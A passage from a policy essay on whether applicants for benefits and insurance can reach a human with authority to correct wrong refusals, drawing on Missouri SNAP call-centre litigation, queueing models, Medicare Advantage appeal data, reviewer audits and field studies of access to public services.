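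Judge David Stras had suggested something similar at the hearing in April, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. He said a court could issue a narrow injunction and hold Missouri in contempt if it disobeyed. That might protect Holmes at her next renewal, but it would not help another caller who is number 692 in the queue. Missouri also complained that Harpool had treated the lawsuit as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position, without following the rules for class actions.

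### Alaska, and Missouri since the ruling

Alaskans brought a class action over slow decisions rather than missed interviews. In *Kamkoff v. Hedberg* (2024), Judge Sharon Gleason ordered the state to process SNAP applications within the legal limits of 7 to 30 days and to report its progress every month. On 21 May 2026 she ruled for the state, finding that the SNAP statutes "do not create privately enforceable rights" (KYUK, *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans' lawsuit over SNAP delays*). Like the Eighth Circuit three months later, she relied on *Medina*, but she also dismissed the due-process claims.

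The plaintiffs' lawyers in the Alaska case appealed in September. Writing for them in *Advocates Appeal in Alaska SNAP Delay Lawsuit*, Fowler (2026) reports that from October 2025 to March 2026 the state processed 46% of ordinary applications, 25% of urgent ones and 31% of renewals on time. The federal government expects 95%. These figures come from the last report Alaska had to file. The reporting duty ended with the injunction, so outsiders will now find it harder to check whether the state is on time. The Eighth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in Alaska, so applicants there may have no due-process claim even though applicants in Missouri do.

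Promptness would have been a poor test of access in Missouri, because an automatic refusal on the thirtieth day counts as a decision made on time.

Missouri has since made applying harder. KCUR's *More Missourians need SNAP benefits* (2026) reports that from 1 October the state required documents for certain household expenses, which goes beyond federal requirements. The state received nearly 46,000 applications that month, about 6% more than a year earlier, but approved about 24,000, about 20% fewer. It processed about 9,300 fewer applications, so rejections fell too. Under Harpool's second benchmark, that slowdown could have looked like an improvement, because an undecided application does not count as a refusal.

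The state says it wants to reduce payment errors. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more will generally have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs, and Missouri's preliminary rate is just below 6%. Christine Woody of Empower Missouri suspects that the state gains by cutting people off, because a household that gets nothing cannot add to the error rate. The figures fit her view but do not prove it, because new work requirements had also taken effect. The state's share of administrative costs rose from 50% to 75% in October 2026, which weakens Harpool's argument that Missouri could easily afford more staff.

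### Why hanging up makes the queue longer

The department had 200 to 300 call-centre staff for all its work. In 2023 it estimated that answering 80% of interview calls within two minutes would take about 400 staff doing nothing else. Daw and colleagues think the department probably used Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres. Erlang-A assumes that callers who hang up never ring again, so each one who gives up permanently shortens the queue. That is reasonable for a shop whose customers can go elsewhere, but most food-aid applicants ring back.

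Their model follows callers through four routes.

- New applicants ring for the first time. Staff answer if they are free, and otherwise the caller waits.
- Some waiting callers hang up. A share of them make a short redial, about three hours later, and others a long redial, about nine working days later. The rest never ring again, and the model treats them as procedural denials.
- Some callers who speak to staff still need to ring back, for example after finding a payslip. They join the long redials.
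- The others receive benefits and ring again when they have to renew, unless they have left the programme by then.

The call centre is overloaded when

λ ≥ c × m × γ/(γ + δ)

Here λ is the number of new applicants a day, c is the number of staff, and m is the number of calls each employee successfully completes in a day. Recipients leave the programme at rate γ and come up for renewal at rate δ.

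Suppose ten employees each complete 20 successful calls a day, or 200 in all, and recipients are three times as likely to renew as to leave. Then γ/(γ + δ) is one quarter, and the average recipient needs four successful calls before leaving the programme. The centre can support 200 ÷ 4, or 50, new applicants a day. If 60 apply each day, the centre is overloaded, and in the long run ten people a day give up for good.

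The number of callers who give up does not depend on how patient they are. Persistence helps one caller get ahead of another, but if everyone tried twice as hard, the queue would be longer, staff would still complete 200 successful calls, and ten people a day would still lose out.

### Call centre 2

Daw and colleagues fitted the model to call-centre records that the court case had made public, covering four Missouri centres from late 2021 to the end of 2023. Call centre 2 had 52 staff, who spent an average of 21.9 minutes on each call. In a nine-hour day, one employee could handle about 25 calls (540 minutes ÷ 21.9), and all 52 could handle about 1,280. The centre received 2,931.5 calls a day, more than twice that number.

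The average wait on the phone line was 38.8 minutes, including callers who gave up, but those who got an answer waited an average of 117.8 minutes. In the model, only about a fifth of daily calls (623.3) came from new applicants. The rest came from people calling back or renewing.

The model estimates that the centre needs 194 staff to bring the average wait below one minute, while Erlang-A estimates 125. If the model is right, an agency that relied on Erlang-A would hire 36% too few people. The gap comes mainly from extra calls in the model, made by people who now give up. Once they got through, they would ring again with missing documents and at each renewal. At 21.9 minutes each, the existing 2,931.5 calls would keep about 119 people busy, which is close to the Erlang-A estimate, but 194 people could handle nearly 4,800 calls. Frustrated callers explain less of the gap, because few people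 hang up when the wait is under a minute.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how often people renew. Daw and colleagues assume every six months, while the appeals court said Missouri's renewals were typically annual. Renewing half as often can at most halve the staff required, so call centre 2 could need anywhere from about 97 to 194 staff. Erlang-A's estimate of 125 falls within that range.

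Under the model, the department would have to cut the average call by 75% to bring waits below two minutes without hiring. Calls at call centre 2 would then average about five and a half minutes, but the department tells applicants in its menu to allow 20 to 30 minutes for the interview. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough. Daw and colleagues add that annual renewals could achieve the same result without hiring, but their formula does not seem to support this, because even 97 is far more than 52.

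### What the model leaves uncertain

The court records did not track redials, so Daw and colleagues had to assume how many callers ring back and how soon. They used the plaintiffs' histories and daily patterns in call volume as a guide and tried a range of values. For call centre 2, their model's estimates of how long answered callers had waited were off by 27 minutes on average. The Erlang-A model did worse, with an estimate of the centre's average wait that was off by 107%.

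The model and Erlang-A give similar staffing figures for two of the other centres, 217 against 203 at one and 58 each at the other. The model's figure of 52 staff for call centre 1 is hard to believe. That centre received 228 calls a day, enough to occupy about nine people, and had 32.5 staff and a four-minute wait. The model's calculations assume an overloaded centre, but call centre 1 was not overloaded by the model's own condition.

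Daw and colleagues also treat deflected callers, whom the system cuts off, as though they had hung up. But a person cut off in the first minute may behave differently from one who gives up after 40 minutes, and in March 2025 the interview line deflected three times as many calls as callers abandoned.

The model describes average flows over a long period, so it cannot estimate an individual applicant's chance of getting an interview within 30 days, which is the figure closest to effective access. Missouri could calculate that chance directly from its own case records.

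## Can the person reached change the outcome, and do they change it rightly?

In Missouri, the staff who conducted food-aid interviews could also process the case, so an applicant who got through had usually reached the right person. In other services, a reviewer may be able to change decisions but seldom do so, or may change the wrong ones. An office can therefore have high effective access and still leave most of its errors uncorrected.

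### Authority, ability and effect

A reviewer has formal authority if the organisation's rules and its software both let her record a different outcome. The software matters because some older Dutch systems let staff add a note to a wrong decision but not delete it. An office can measure formal authority by sampling review requests and calculating the share in which the first person to examine the case could have entered a new decision without asking anyone else.

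Whether the person reached can change the outcome may vary from case to case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county will investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers can usually set a report aside on their own, but need a supervisor's agreement if the county's risk-scoring software has marked it for mandatory investigation.

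A reviewer's practical ability to change a decision depends on time, information and freedom from penalties for disagreeing. An official needs ten minutes to check the cleaner's payslips, but one who has to close 90 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has only five minutes for each. The office can report the time reviewers have as a fraction of the time a careful review takes, which here is a half. For information, it can use its case system's logs to count how often reviewers opened the applicant's documents before confirming a refusal.

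Penalties for overriding the system are harder to detect because managers seldom write them down. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the British regulator's advice that reviewers should know how often the system could be wrong and feel confident that overriding it will not count against them. An ordinary productivity target can weaken that confidence. If confirming a refusal takes two minutes and reversing one takes half an hour of paperwork, a reviewer could confirm 15 refusals in the time it takes to reverse one. An auditor can time both tasks and check whether reviewers who reverse more decisions get worse appraisals than equally accurate colleagues.

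Measuring a reviewer's actual effect requires two figures. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the false-reversal rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Ordinary records contain neither, because they don't show which decisions were wrong. Most organisations have only a reversal rate, which counts right and wrong changes alike.

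### Reading a reversal rate

In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to monitor the outcomes of human reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the automated system. But the reversal rate may also be high because only people with very strong cases appeal, because reviewers are generous, or because applicants add a missing document when they appeal. A low rate may mean that the original decisions were sound or that reviewers approve whatever the software proposes.

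Suppose another office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 of those refusals. Assume the reviewers are always right. Then 80 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 20 were correct, but nobody has checked the other 900. The office made 80 errors if all 900 were correct and 980 if all 900 were wrong, so the 80% reversal rate is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 8% to 98%.

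In general, with N refusals, A appeals and R reversals, the number of wrong refusals lies between R and R + (N − A).

The office can narrow this range by re-deciding a random sample of the cases nobody appealed. If it re-decides 100 of the 900 and finds 30 wrong, it can estimate that about 270 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives about 350 wrong refusals, of which appeals caught about 23%. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 30% is about nine points, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 270 to 430, and the share caught from 19% to 30%.

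The reversal rate can rise when the office makes appealing harder. Suppose it introduces a long form and only the 20 people with the clearest cases complete it. If reviewers reverse 19 of those refusals, the rate rises from 80% to 95%, but the office corrects only 19 of its 350 errors instead of 80. The reversal rate is much more useful when reported with the share of refusals that people appeal and the estimated share of errors that appeals correct.

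The result of a re-decision audit also depends on what the auditors look at. If they worked only from the file, they would confirm the cleaner's refusal, because the file lists only the one employer that fitted on the form. They have to ask her whether anything is missing. They should also re-decide some approvals, mixed in with the refusals, so that they can't tell how each case was originally decided. This would also show how many people the office wrongly approved.

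### Medicare Advantage appeals

Medicare Advantage in the United States is a real example on a very large scale. Private insurers receive a fixed payment per member to provide cover under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. They require approval in advance (prior authorisation) for many expensive treatments. Insurers use both staff and software to assess these requests, and their reported figures do not separate the two.

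*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000). By the method used for the invented office, between 380,000 and 4 million denials were wrong, or between 9% and 98% of the total.

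Even the lower limit is uncertain, because KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a required document. In that case, the insurer was right to deny the request on the information it had, but the patient still needed someone who would accept the document.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The 67% can't be compared directly with the earlier 80.7% because it covers fewer insurers, leaves out urgent requests and gives more weight to insurers with more members.

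Insurers also only have to publish percentages for 2025, not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the range of possible errors. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials doesn't have to say whether it received any appeals. The published reversal rates ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. For 2024, when insurers did report the number of appeals, only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials were appealed.

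A breakdown by type of care shows that a reversal rate can be misleading. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives government figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last two columns here are calculated from the others.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
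|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17% to 99% |

Appeals overturned a similar share of all denials in each group. Skilled nursing denials look far worse than the others by reversal rate because they were overturned much more often when appealed, but patients seeking skilled nursing appealed least often.

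The skilled nursing figures come from the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), concludes that some patients were refused care they needed and raises concern about the denials that nobody appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed.

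An insurer may also reverse a denial for its own reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to grant those it gets. In two other markets without this automatic step, insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed denials in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in federal marketplace plans. The types of patient and treatment also differ between these markets, so the independent review may explain only part of the gap.

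### What re-deciding the denials found

Before these reports, HHS OIG had made its own decisions on a sample of denied requests. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) covers prior-authorisation denials by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. The auditors drew a random sample of 250 denials and excluded three ineligible ones. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules examined the files, and doctors examined those that depended on medical need.

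An estimated 13.3% of the denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met Medicare's rules, or about 1,631 of the 12,273 denials the insurers issued that week. Within three months, the insurers had reversed 343 of these 1,631 denials (about 21%), mostly after an appeal. That share is a rough estimate, because the insurers had reversed only a few of the denials in the sample.

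In the sample, insurers reversed every appealed denial that the auditors faulted. Most of the errors went uncorrected because nobody had appealed them.

The audit may understate the number of errors. One doctor's opinion was enough to confirm a denial, but a panel of three had to agree before the auditors could find a treatment medically necessary. It may also overstate them, because Medicare's guidance was unclear about when insurers could apply stricter criteria of their own. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the auditors' doctors judged that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

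Some successful appeals do not correct an error of this kind. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of denials on appeal, since people appealed 7.5% of them and won more than 80% of those appeals. The audit found that 2.8% of denials (upper limit 5.7%) were both wrong and reversed within three months. The two sources cover different insurers and periods, but the gap may also reflect appeals that supplied missing evidence.

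ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the audit misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That is compatible with the audit's findings. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13.3% of those denials are wrong, only about one request in 150 ends in a wrong denial, but more than one in eight of the people refused are refused wrongly. At the rate found in that week, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests in a year.

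A reversal also counts the same however late it comes. One cancer patient in the audit waited five weeks for an insurer to reverse its denial of a scan that doctors needed to decide on her treatment. This would count as a success in the insurer's reversal rate, but effective access depends on whether she was heard before the delay harmed her.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An audit can reveal errors that no reviewer has seen. To find out whether reviewers would catch an error put in front of them, an office can run a seeded test by placing cases with known answers in their normal queue. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage.

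The office first needs an independent panel to choose some closed cases and agree on the right answers. Staff then change the names and other identifying details and spread the cases thinly among real ones over several months. They must make sure that no decision on a seeded case reaches a real person.

Seeded cases should include correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Suppose the office seeds 100 of each. Reviewers A and B both reverse 60 of the wrong refusals, a catch rate of 60%. But A reverses only 10 of the correct refusals, while B reverses 55, so B barely distinguishes wrong refusals from correct ones.

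The office would not notice this from its reversal rate, and anyone who took a high rate as evidence of a fair hearing would prefer B. If 350 of 1,000 refusals were wrong and every case went to review, A would correct 210 errors and reverse 65 correct refusals, for a reversal rate of about 28%. B would correct the same 210 errors but reverse about 358 correct refusals, for a rate of 57%.

With 100 wrong refusals, the margin of error on a 60% catch rate is about ten points, so the test is better for comparing teams or procedures than for ranking individual officials. Reviewers who recognise the seeded cases may take extra care with them, much as IRS employees learned to recognise test callers. If the office seeds too many errors, reviewers may become more alert than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The test also has to include new evidence in some cases, or it will measure only whether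 reviewers notice mistakes already visible in the file.

A software fault in Allegheny County created something close to a seeded test with real cases. The county's tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as past contact with child welfare services. After the tool came into use in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and her co-authors later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

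The workers sent 66% of all reports marked for mandatory investigation to investigators, but only 57% of those the tool would not have marked if it had worked properly. They overrode 43% of these false alarms, but they may not have recognized every one as false, because they also overrode about a third of all marked reports. The nine-point difference between the two rates is better evidence that they could tell which alarms were false, but it is modest.

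Workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they opened a case or offered services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. These outcomes support the workers' judgement more than the scores alone could. The study otherwise counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the one the tool should have shown, and that score may itself have been a poor estimate of the danger.

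De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute these results partly to working conditions. Workers still heard the call and could look up the original records, where the data were correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the study does not establish whether workers hired later would do as well. Research reviewed in the paper links excessive reliance on software to time pressure and complex tasks. Reviewers did much worse in Michigan's unemployment fraud system, where 44% of the accusations they handled were still wrong after review.

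### What regulators and courts accept

European data-protection law gives people special rights over important decisions that software makes alone. An organisation could avoid those rules by having an employee approve each decision, so regulators and courts have had to define when a person's involvement is real. Under EU guidance, which the ICO has quoted, a reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

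The ICO's draft guidance goes further. The person must understand the system's limits and be involved before the decision takes effect, with the same authority and data as a later reviewer. They must be involved in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as involvement. In the ICO's example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for lateness. A human-resources manager who reviews the data and then decides whether to issue a warning is meaningfully involved.

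Many employers may fall short of this standard. The ICO's evidence from about 30 employers suggested that many hiring decisions involve so little human judgement that they count as automated, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. British law no longer generally prohibits such decisions. Since 5 February 2026 it has allowed them more freely as long as organisations provide safeguards, including human review on request, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The quality of that review therefore matters more than it did.

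The best-known court ruling on the subject concerns drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had dismissed some drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had checked the software's findings. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as fully automated, which entitled the drivers to an explanation. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets allowed them to withhold it. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the ruling.

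Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that the court also treated several other processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. The drivers won but did not immediately get what they had asked for. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

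These legal tests concern whether human involvement was real, and they set no minimum for the time a reviewer spends or the share of errors she catches. A company could meet many of the ICO's criteria on paper with reviewers who never disagree with the software. If they approve several thousand decisions in a row, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be looking. The records will be the same in both cases, but a seeded test would distinguish them.

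### Does the reviewer have to be human?

If people mainly want the right decision in time, software might correct mistakes better than a human reviewer. The housing office could change its form to accept several employers and recheck every refusal caused by an income mismatch. That could correct the cleaner's case overnight. It could also correct the cases of people who never asked for a review, which a human reviewer who waits for requests can't do.

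Human reviewers also make mistakes. The 2022 Medicare audit found that 18% of refusals to pay for treatment patients had already received should have been approved. Most of the wrong refusals in the sample came from human error during manual checks, such as overlooking a document, or from errors in the insurers' software. Software errors can affect more claims. One insurer's badly programmed system picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider, and the insurer thought the fault might have affected 163 other claims. But once an insurer finds a fault like this, it can correct all the claims together.

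In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considers several reasons for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the worry that software does not treat them as individuals. He finds that none justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also address discrimination, privacy and due process.

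Other legal scholars value human judgement for more than its accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, which software cannot be. The argument is stronger for a criminal trial than for a rent application, where most applicants probably care more about the rent than about who judges them. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to challenge automated decisions. Their proposal is more relevant to the cleaner, because she has facts the system lacks.

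Huq's proposal is hard for one person to use. Software is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the decisions it gives a 90% chance of being right are right. The cleaner could not show from her own refusal alone that the system was badly calibrated, and even a well-calibrated system would be wrong about some people. But she could show someone three payslips. This supports a right to have new evidence considered, though it doesn't prove that a human has to consider it. Software that could read the payslips, check that they were genuine and change the decision would solve her problem.

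Software is less likely to help when the rule does not fit the case. It may accept a late document because its designers expected late documents, but they cannot anticipate every circumstance. An automated reviewer may also repeat the original mistake if it relies on the same incorrect record. People could still prefer a human even when software is more accurate. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 Americans, each of whom considered a decision about health insurance, hiring, a prison sentence or a mortgage. In three of the four scenarios, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker, often because they thought a person could consider context and things that are hard to quantify.

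That preference deserves some weight, but the survey doesn't show that human decisions are better. Participants also judged imagined cases, and they answered questions about the original decision, not a review of it. Someone who has waited two weeks for a human reviewer might choose differently.

### A fair test of human against automated review

A fair test would compare the whole process, including the wait as well as the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose an office randomly assigns refusals to different kinds of review, and each group contains 1,000 wrong refusals (an invented number).

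| Type of review | Wrong refusals reviewed in time | Share of those corrected | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, current staffing | 240 | 90% | 216 |
| Human, with enough staff | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| Automated | 950 | 70% | 665 |

The human reviewer is more accurate than the software, but at current staffing corrects less than a third as many errors. With enough staff, human review would correct more. Comparing accuracy alone would favour the human regardless of staffing, while comparing the software with an understaffed office would understate what human review can do. The office should therefore test human review at a staffing level it could afford to maintain, and report what each option costs.

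It could also use both automated and human review. After automated review, 335 errors would remain. If 40% of those people then reached a human reviewer in time, and she corrected 90% of their cases, she would fix about 121 more errors, bringing the total to 786. The remaining cases are probably harder than average, so 90% may be optimistic. If she corrected only 50%, the total would be 732, still slightly better than well-staffed human review alone.

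Both kinds of reviewer should have the same evidence and the same chance to receive more from the applicant. The office should test the software on errors the original system actually made, because its results on a general set of cases won't show whether it repeats that system's mistakes. An independent panel should then re-decide every case without knowing which kind of review it had, and count the correct refusals that each kind reversed. The office should correct the decision for every applicant the panel finds was wrongly refused, whichever kind of review they had.

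The office would need about 350 wrong refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correcting 60% and 70% of errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 35% of its refusals were wrong, it would need about 1,000 refusals per group. The office could also ask people who lost their reviews whether they had been able to explain their case and whether they understood the result. Their answers would show whether automated review gives them the participation and reasons that defenders of human decisions value.

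## What happens to the least advantaged, and how should a measure show it?

An office that chooses the review process with the most corrections overall may still leave one group of applicants with hardly any. Field studies can show who loses when a service withdraws human help and who benefits when it adds some. These studies all cover changes made before today's AI systems, and they measured applications, approvals and enrolment rather than effective access.

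Economists disagree about who drops out when a service becomes harder to use. Some argue that queues and forms mainly deter people with less need, who have better uses for their time. Others expect these obstacles to deter people who are poor or ill or have little education, because those people find forms and phone calls hardest.

### Closing Social Security offices

The SSA has closed 118 of its local offices since 2000. Staff in these offices help people claim disability benefits by checking earnings and savings and collecting medical records, but a state agency decides whether the applicant is disabled. The closures therefore removed people who help with claims but have no authority over the medical decision.

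Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs more than two years later. The two groups had followed the same trend beforehand, so the later group indicates what would have happened without a closure.

After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, and both effects lasted at least two years. For every 3.3 applications lost, 2.6 approvals were lost, or almost 80%. In the comparison areas, about 55% of applications were approved, so the people who stayed away were more likely to qualify than the average applicant.

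| Applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| Finished high school | 7% |
| Finished college | 5% |
| Earned $5,000 a year or less before applying | 11% |
| Earned more than $25,000 | 4% |
| Never approved | 5% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, recovery possible | 17% |
| Approved at first, recovery not expected | 3% |

People with little education and low earnings dropped out most. The pattern by severity of disability is less simple, since people with the most severe conditions mostly applied anyway. The largest fall, reported as 34%, was among people whom the state refuses at first and approves on appeal. The percentages are logarithmic approximations, which overstate large falls, so the actual fall is nearer 29%. These applicants probably depend most on someone to help them through the process. But the figure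 may also include people who still applied, were refused and did not appeal, because the records would count them as never approved. Deshpande and Li assume that the closures did not change how applicants were sorted into these categories.

Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall to longer drives, compared with 54% to crowding at neighbouring offices and 42% to other burdens of changing office. Walk-in visitors waited about five minutes longer on average, and staff took 3.4 more days to process a claim. The crowding also affected people who already used those offices, and applications from their areas fell by 4.6%. Online claims rose by 14%, but mostly from people who had finished high school, so they did not make up for the lost offices among the least educated.

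Whether the closures were worthwhile depends on who counts as deserving. Under the agency's standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved. If only people with the most severe disabilities count, the estimated savings slightly exceed the costs.

### Replacing caseworkers in Indiana

Indiana made a more drastic change in December 2006, when it awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its welfare services. About 1,500 of the 2,200 staff at the state's welfare agency moved to IBM's call centres. Families had dealt face to face with a local caseworker who knew their case, but now they applied online or by phone and spoke to a different person each time. State officials still made the final decisions on eligibility, so the change is evidence about withdrawing personal help, not about software that decides cases.

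Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, report that the call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered and that the backlog of documents waiting for staff grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document could be enough for a refusal. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she called to explain.

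The system had reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties when the state halted the expansion in January 2009. Wu and Meyer compared these counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous, and linked the benefit records of nearly three million people to tax data. One year after the change, enrolment was 15% lower for food aid, 24% lower for cash welfare and 4% lower for Medicaid. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower.

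Different people lost out at application and at renewal. People who left food aid in the automated counties had 7.9% lower past incomes and a 5.1% higher rate of disability than those who left in other counties. People who joined in the automated counties also had lower incomes (by 8.9%) and a higher rate of disability (by 6.7%) than those who joined elsewhere, which suggests that the applicants who failed to get in were less needy. Wu and Meyer think this is because hassle deters both the least needy, who are more common among new applicants, and the most needy, who are more common among people renewing.

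An overall average hides this. The new system cut off many of the poorest people, yet those still receiving food aid in the automated counties had incomes 2.8% lower than the comparison predicts. An official who looked only at current recipients might therefore have concluded that the system directed help to poorer people.

Some of the people the system kept out were probably ineligible, since Indiana's rate of overpayment fell sharply compared with the national rate. The finding about new applicants is also less certain than it looks, because some of the poorer people who joined may have been former recipients who reapplied after the system cut them off. The change also coincided with a deep recession, though comparisons with neighbouring states gave similar results. High-poverty counties lost 8.3 percentage points more of their food-aid enrolment than other counties, while counties with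 high unemployment lost less.

### Helping people apply

Offering help can widen the gap between groups even when everyone who accepts it gains. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, studied 31,888 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food aid but did not receive it. They randomly assigned people to receive nothing, a letter with the state's phone number, or a similar letter with the number of a charity whose staff filled in the application with callers and helped them collect documents.

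Nine months later, 6% of people who received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received only information and 18% of those who could also get help. About 30% of people called in response to each letter, so the higher enrolment among those who could get help came from the help itself, not from more people calling.

The people the letters brought in were less needy than those who enrolled on their own. Food aid rises as income falls, and enrolled people who had received no letter got an average of $146 a month, compared with $101 for those in the group with help. If the letters deterred no one who would have enrolled anyway, these averages imply that the additional enrollees received just under $80 a month on average. The additional enrollees were also healthier, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The 70% who never called were needier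 than the callers in all these respects.

A manager who looked only at the gap between groups might therefore count the help as a failure, although it tripled enrolment at a cost of about $60 per additional person. The letters were the weak point because they could help only people who opened them and decided to act. A simpler route into the programme may reach people the letters miss. Kleinman (2026), in *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs*, studied a policy that made it easier for elderly people already on another federal benefit for people with low incomes to get food aid. Take-up rose by 8 to 13 percentage points. The increase seemed larger among people likely to be short of food, though this evidence is only suggestive.

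### Letting applicants choose the time

An experiment in Los Angeles County comes closest to testing access to an authorised human. The county used to give food-aid applicants an interview time without asking when they were free. In late 2018 and early 2019, it refused one in three applications made through the website GetCalFresh because of a missed interview, compared with 6.5% for ineligibility. Fortune (2024) reports that, among working families and students, as many as 40% of otherwise eligible applicants were refused for missing an interview.

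Between October 2020 and May 2021, Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues sent a random three-quarters of 64,798 applicants a number they could ring for an interview whenever the line was open (*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, 2023). Callers waited an average of 2.5 minutes. The county approved 28% of these applicants within five days, compared with 14% of the others. After 30 days it had approved 55%, compared with 49%. Some people who had missed out reapplied, so the difference shrank to 2.2 percentage points after five months.

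In Los Angeles, the gains were largest among people in extreme need who qualified for emergency benefits. The Pennsylvania letters had the opposite effect, perhaps because everyone in the Los Angeles study had already applied and didn't need persuading. The change in Los Angeles removed an obstacle that applicants still faced.

Only about half of the people who received the number called it, and callers were somewhat less likely to be in unstable housing. The experiment covered only people who had applied online, in English, Spanish or Chinese, and had left a phone number or email address, so it could not show what happens to someone with no internet connection. It also left some doubt about whether the new line drew staff away from other applicants, because the estimated effect on their approval rate ranged from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 0.8.

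Daw and colleagues cite a study of food aid renewal in which people with later interview dates had less time to rearrange a missed interview and were less likely to keep their aid, even if they were eligible.

### Gap, ratio, level and percentile

In the invented benefits office, effective access is 20% overall, but this average can hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 500 wrongly refused people belong to the worst-served group, the one with the lowest effective access among those compared. Eight of them (8%) get a timely hearing, compared with 92 of the other 400 (23%).

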